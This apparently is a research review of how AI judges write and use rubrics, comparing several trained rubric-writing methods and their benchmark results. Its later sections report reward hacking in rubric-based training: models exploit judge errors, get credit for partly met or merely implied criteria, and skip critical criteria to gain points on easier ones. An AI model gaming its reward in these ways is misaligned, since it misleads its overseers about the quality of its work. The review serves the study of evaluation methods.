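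Before seeing the answers, the models mostly wrote criteria that restated the request. For a question about breakfast cereal, one model required a detailed assessment of added sugars, while a dietitian set limits of less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. The dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring the answer to ask follow-up questions. The models wrote none, either before or after seeing the answers, much like the RubricBench rubric that did not address the missing interest rate.

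After reading the answers, the models tended to turn what they found into criteria. When one answer to the algebra problem multiplied both sides by 4, a model added a criterion that the response should identify this as the next step. The experts also picked up features they liked, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone, but unlike the models, they added criteria for what was wrong or missing as well. For example, one dietitian who saw an answer recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling wrote that a response should include neither.

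If a judge writes its rubric this way, a mistake in the better-looking response can become a requirement, and anything both responses omit will never appear in the rubric. However, the study was qualitative and did not check whether either set of criteria led to more accurate verdicts. It also deliberately gave the models minimal instructions, and telling them to look for errors and omissions might have produced better criteria.

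Newer results suggest that reading separate sample answers before writing a rubric gives much of the benefit of reading the responses to be judged. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4o was more accurate on both JudgeBench and human preferences with rubrics written after seeing such samples than with rubrics written from the prompt alone. The samples could not bias the criteria towards either response in the pair.

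To measure contamination, an experimenter could show the rubric writer only one response from each pair, chosen at random, and have a separate judge apply the rubric to both. Without contamination, the response the writer saw would win half the time. If it won 60% of the time, being seen by the writer would be giving it an advantage unrelated to its quality.

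## Rubric writers trained on human preferences

A judge that writes its own rubric normally gets no feedback on whether its criteria led to the right verdict. Researchers can provide that feedback by keeping, weighting or rewarding criteria according to whether they lead to the right verdicts. If accuracy then rises sharply while the judge still scores item by item, the weakness of self-written rubrics comes from the lack of feedback rather than the rubric format.

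### Rewarding principles that lead to the right verdict

After finding that GPT-4o's own principles barely helped it, Liu and colleagues trained a judge to write better ones. Their main model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, is based on Gemma-2-27B. It reads the request and the responses before writing its principles, so the principles are a response-aware rubric. It then criticises the responses in light of these principles and scores each one from 1 to 10.

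Training starts with cases where the best response is already known. The untrained model judges each case several times. The researchers throw out attempts with the wrong verdict, along with cases the model always got right, and fine-tune the model on what remains. For some cases, they tell the model which response is best and keep its attempt if its scores agree. With these hints, the model sometimes cuts its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

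In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes principles, a critique and scores for each case. It receives a reward of +1 if it gives the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. When there is only one response to judge, it receives +1 only if its score matches the known score. Nobody grades the principles themselves, so a principle becomes more common only if correct verdicts tend to follow it.

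After training, the judge can assess a case several times, writing a new rubric each time, and add up the scores. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether each attempt had reached the right verdict, so that they could add up scores from only the more promising half. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of benchmark results.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
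| Ordinary AI judge from the same base model | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 69.9% |
| The same, without principles | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 draws | 70.6% |
| The same, without principles | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 draws | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 draws | 72.8% |

The principles added 2.4 points in a single run and 2.6 with eight draws. These gains are modest, but the comparison changes little besides the principles.

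Liu and colleagues think voting works because more draws bring in a wider range of principles. The table only weakly supports this, since going from one run to eight draws added 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without. The paper reports a larger gain of 2.7 points from voting, but the baseline there is a single run with random sampling, which scored 67.9%. Much of that gain therefore makes up for accuracy lost to randomness. The last 1.8 points in the table come from the second model, which writes no criteria.

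On questions with checkable answers, a model the researchers trained to output only a number scored 66.7%, compared with 59.8% for the one that wrote principles.

### A shared bank of criteria

Sun and colleagues used human preferences to build a bank of reusable criteria. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns from about 36,600 response pairs in HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. It works as follows:

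1. GPT-OSS-120B sees a request and two responses, with the preferred one marked, and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better. Software merges near-duplicates.
2. For each criterion, the judge passes or fails both responses and names the better one. This gives a difference between −1.25 and 1.25.
3. A small neural network, the selector, reads only the request and decides which criteria are relevant. Each criterion also has a general weight that is the same for every request.
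4. The researchers fit the selector and the weights so that preferred responses win by a clear margin.
5. They collect the near-misses, where the preferred response lost or barely won. A model writes plausible but worse answers to those requests, and the researchers mine the harder pairs for new criteria.

The margin between two responses is:

margin = sum over criteria of (relevance to the request × general weight × difference between the responses)

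After three rounds, the bank held 1,024 criteria. For a new case, the selector picks six of them before the judge receives either response. The judge then applies them in a single call, one fewer than it needs when it writes its own rubric.

On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% with the bank, compared with 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human-written ones. Four other judges that were not used to build the bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with it. Judges can therefore score these pairs accurately item by item without a person writing a rubric for each case.

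Removing or changing one part at a time shows where the gain comes from.

| Version | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8% |
| Only the top criterion for each request | 81.5% |
| No model-written inferior answers | 79.0% |
| New criteria mined from all pairs, not just near-misses | 77.6% |
| Criteria describe a good response instead of separating two | 73.5% |
| Six criteria with equal weights | 64.3% |

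Going back to descriptive criteria lowered performance by 9.3 points, which supports Sun and colleagues' explanation of the rubric gap. But giving the six criteria equal weights lowered it by 18.5 points, twice as much, and the top criterion alone did nearly as well as the full set. Learning which criterion should decide a case seems to have helped the method most, but a judge writing a rubric from the request alone has to guess this.

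### Quality or the annotators' conventions

RubricBench also took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.9% of training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test data, so the bank probably did not memorise the answers. It may still have learned the preferences of HelpSteer3's labellers. Some of its highest-weighted criteria reward inviting the user to continue the conversation or putting Python code in a formatted block. Sun and colleagues note that HelpSteer3's preferences about code often depend more on presentation than on whether the program works.

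The selector's choices also match the subjects in RubricBench poorly. By the paper's count, it used safety criteria 14,603 times, coding criteria 32 times and science criteria twice, although about half the pairs concern coding, science or maths and only 7% concern safety. Accuracy was still above 82% on coding and science, so criteria about other things must have decided nearly all of those cases. However, the counts add up to far more than six per pair, so it is unclear exactly what they measure.

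On the three broader benchmarks described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2% with the bank and 87.0% with no rubric, but accuracy in some categories changed much more. Accuracy on precise instructions rose from 67.5% to 81.9%, while safety fell by 9 points on one benchmark and 11 on another. The drop in safety would be expected if the datasets have different conventions about when to refuse. Sun and colleagues also note that HelpSteer3 has few examples of refusals.

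Other results suggest that the bank did more than copy conventions. On RubricBench, it slightly outperformed the human-written rubrics on programming problems from MBPP and science questions from GPQA, neither of which comes from HelpSteer3. The bank and the human rubrics also made different mistakes. They disagreed on 26.8% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs from HelpSteer3 and pairs from elsewhere would do much to settle the question.

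The bank also lacks criteria written for the specific case. When a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction, the learned criteria favoured a bulleted list of suggestions over the rewritten text, because none of them covered whether the response had done the task. When another user pasted in 29 numbers with no explanation, the criteria favoured a response that gave a confident calculation over one that asked what the numbers were.

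### Learning without human preferences

Human preferences are expensive to collect in every new field, so some researchers have tried to train rubric writers without them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, first fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on about 207,000 model-written rubrics. Then they had the model write eight rubrics for each request. A separate model wrote one response to satisfy each rubric, and marked all eight responses against all eight rubrics. The main reward was:

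reward for a rubric = average share of the available points that its response earns across all eight rubrics

Suppose one rubric for the walking tour leaves out rest breaks. The response written for it will probably leave them out too, and will lose points on the rubrics that include them. But if all eight rubrics leave out rest breaks, no response will lose points for omitting them. The method can therefore correct occasional omissions, but not those the model makes every time.

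Testing a rubric by the response it produces has an advantage over asking a model which rubric looks better. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives a case in which a model that compared two rubrics directly favoured the one that led to the worse response.

Chen and colleagues tested their models on 700 requests in health, finance, law and research, each with an expert-written rubric and eight responses. They checked whether the model's rubric and the expert's put the responses in the same order.

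| Rubric writer | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Rubric length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.17 | 40% | 236 |
| After fine-tuning on model-written rubrics | 0.32 | 56% | – |
| After learning from its own rubrics | 0.45 | 61% | 1,253 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 58% | 647 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 54% | 511 |

A small model matched GPT-5.2 after learning from its own rubrics. Part of the improvement may come from length, because its rubrics were about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, and a longer list gives finer scores and fewer ties. Ties probably count as errors here, since several of the other rubric writers ordered fewer than half the pairs correctly. The same AI judge applied both the generated and the expert rubrics, so a mistake it made with both would look like agreement.

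*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) takes its preference pairs from the model's own outputs. A single Qwen3-8B model writes both answers and rubrics, while a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the answers and stays fixed. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps each. In one, the model learns to write answers that score well on its rubrics. In the other, it learns to write rubrics that make its current answers outscore earlier ones, typically from 20 to 100 steps before. The paper also tests two other ways of making pairs, one of which compares answers written with and without a rubric.

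The method assumes that later answers are better. If training has only made them longer, a rubric that favors length will earn a reward, and the next phase will make the answers even longer.

With the small judge, the trained rubrics reached 43.4% accuracy on JudgeBench, up from 36.0% before training but still worse than guessing. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the judge, they reached 62.3%, up from 46.6%. Some of the improvement came from putting answers into the rubric. The share of criteria that included a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For example, the rubric for a geometry problem with a perimeter of 48 required a maximum area of 144, so the small judge only had to look for that number. This works if the rubric writer has solved the problem correctly, but otherwise the reward will reinforce the model's own mistake.

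The methods differ in what they count as evidence for a good rubric, and in when they produce the criteria.

| Method | Evidence that the criteria are good | When the criteria are written |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | The response labelled best gets the highest score | After seeing the responses |
| Support Vector Rubrics | The response people preferred wins | In advance, for all cases |
| GenRubric | A response that follows the rubric also does well on the model's other rubrics | From the request alone |
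| EvoLM | The model's newer answers beat its older ones | From the request alone |

Only DeepSeek-GRM and Support Vector Rubrics train on labels from outside the model. GenRubric and EvoLM can make criteria more complete or easier to apply, but their training provides no signal when the model's standard of quality differs from people's.

### Rubrics as rewards

Li and colleagues also tested the rubrics in training. Models trained with EvoLM's rubrics averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for those trained with GPT-4.1's. A conventional reward model, which outputs a score without any criteria, produced the worst result, 59.7%, although it was far more accurate on JudgeBench, at 79.1%. Nearly all of EvoLM's lead over GPT-4.1 came from one coding test. Without that test, the averages are 67.7% and 67.4%, and the conventional reward model is still about 7 points behind.

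A judge can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor source of rewards. The benchmark's responses are fixed and were not written to score well with that judge. A model in training keeps producing new answers and repeats whatever scored well, so it tends to find the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers. This does little harm on a benchmark, but if a model in training writes eight bad answers to a request, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one passes and the model learns from it. Answers of that kind then become more common, and the judge's error rate rises above 5%.

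Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with ready-made rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models then marked the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected.

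| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Although GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the frontier models on 83% of medical criteria before training, most of the new progress it reported by the end was false. HealthBench scores were consistent with this. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain, while with GPT-OSS-120B they kept rising.

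In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or omitted. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The mix of mistakes was similar for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

A stronger judge does not help with faults that the rubric never mentions. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, AI judges using the rubrics preferred it to the original, while AI judges without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a factual error goes unchecked because the rubric lacks an essential criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a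 model in training can also learn to skip a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones.

People can still prefer the outputs of models trained on rubrics. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a model extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers. Qwen3-30B learned to write research plans for these goals without seeing the rubrics, and a frozen copy of it used the rubrics to grade the plans. The rubric writer had read how the original researchers solved the problem, so it knew much more than a judge working from the request alone.

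Twenty-five experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 machine learning goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They thought the trained model's plans were sounder and met more of the requirements, but found them clearer in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in only 36%.

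The grading instructions did cover feasibility, because every rubric item also had to meet seven general guidelines, including one on cost and effort. The grader judged that the plans became more efficient during training, but Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, judged that they became less efficient. In this case, the grader could not apply this criterion well.

Two precautions may explain why these results were better than those of Mahmoud and colleagues. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words after noticing that training made them much longer. They also used the model from step 100, because after about step 120 its own grades kept rising while Claude's began to diverge. The experts therefore saw no plans from the stage when the grades had become misleading.

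Monitoring of this kind requires a better judge than the one used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, with a stronger model from another family marking the answers every 20 steps. A developer training the most capable model has no stronger model to use, and Goel and colleagues say human experts would have to do the checking. Another approach is to change the rubric during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the model's errors while trying to preserve the original requirements.

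Song and colleagues tested whether rewards based on independently written rubrics track quality for longer during training. They trained two reward models from Llama-3-8B, one on preferences from the shared WritingBench checklist and one on preferences from MERG, in which each judge writes its own rubric. With the checklist, quality peaked at step 400 and then declined, whereas MERG's scores stayed in line with quality until step 1,200. This could mean that MERG's criteria were harder to game, even though its judges agreed less with each other. But the experiment was preliminary and used one small model and a subset of the tasks. The paper's main text also does not explain how the researchers measured true quality. If they used rubrics like MERG's, the comparison would favour MERG.
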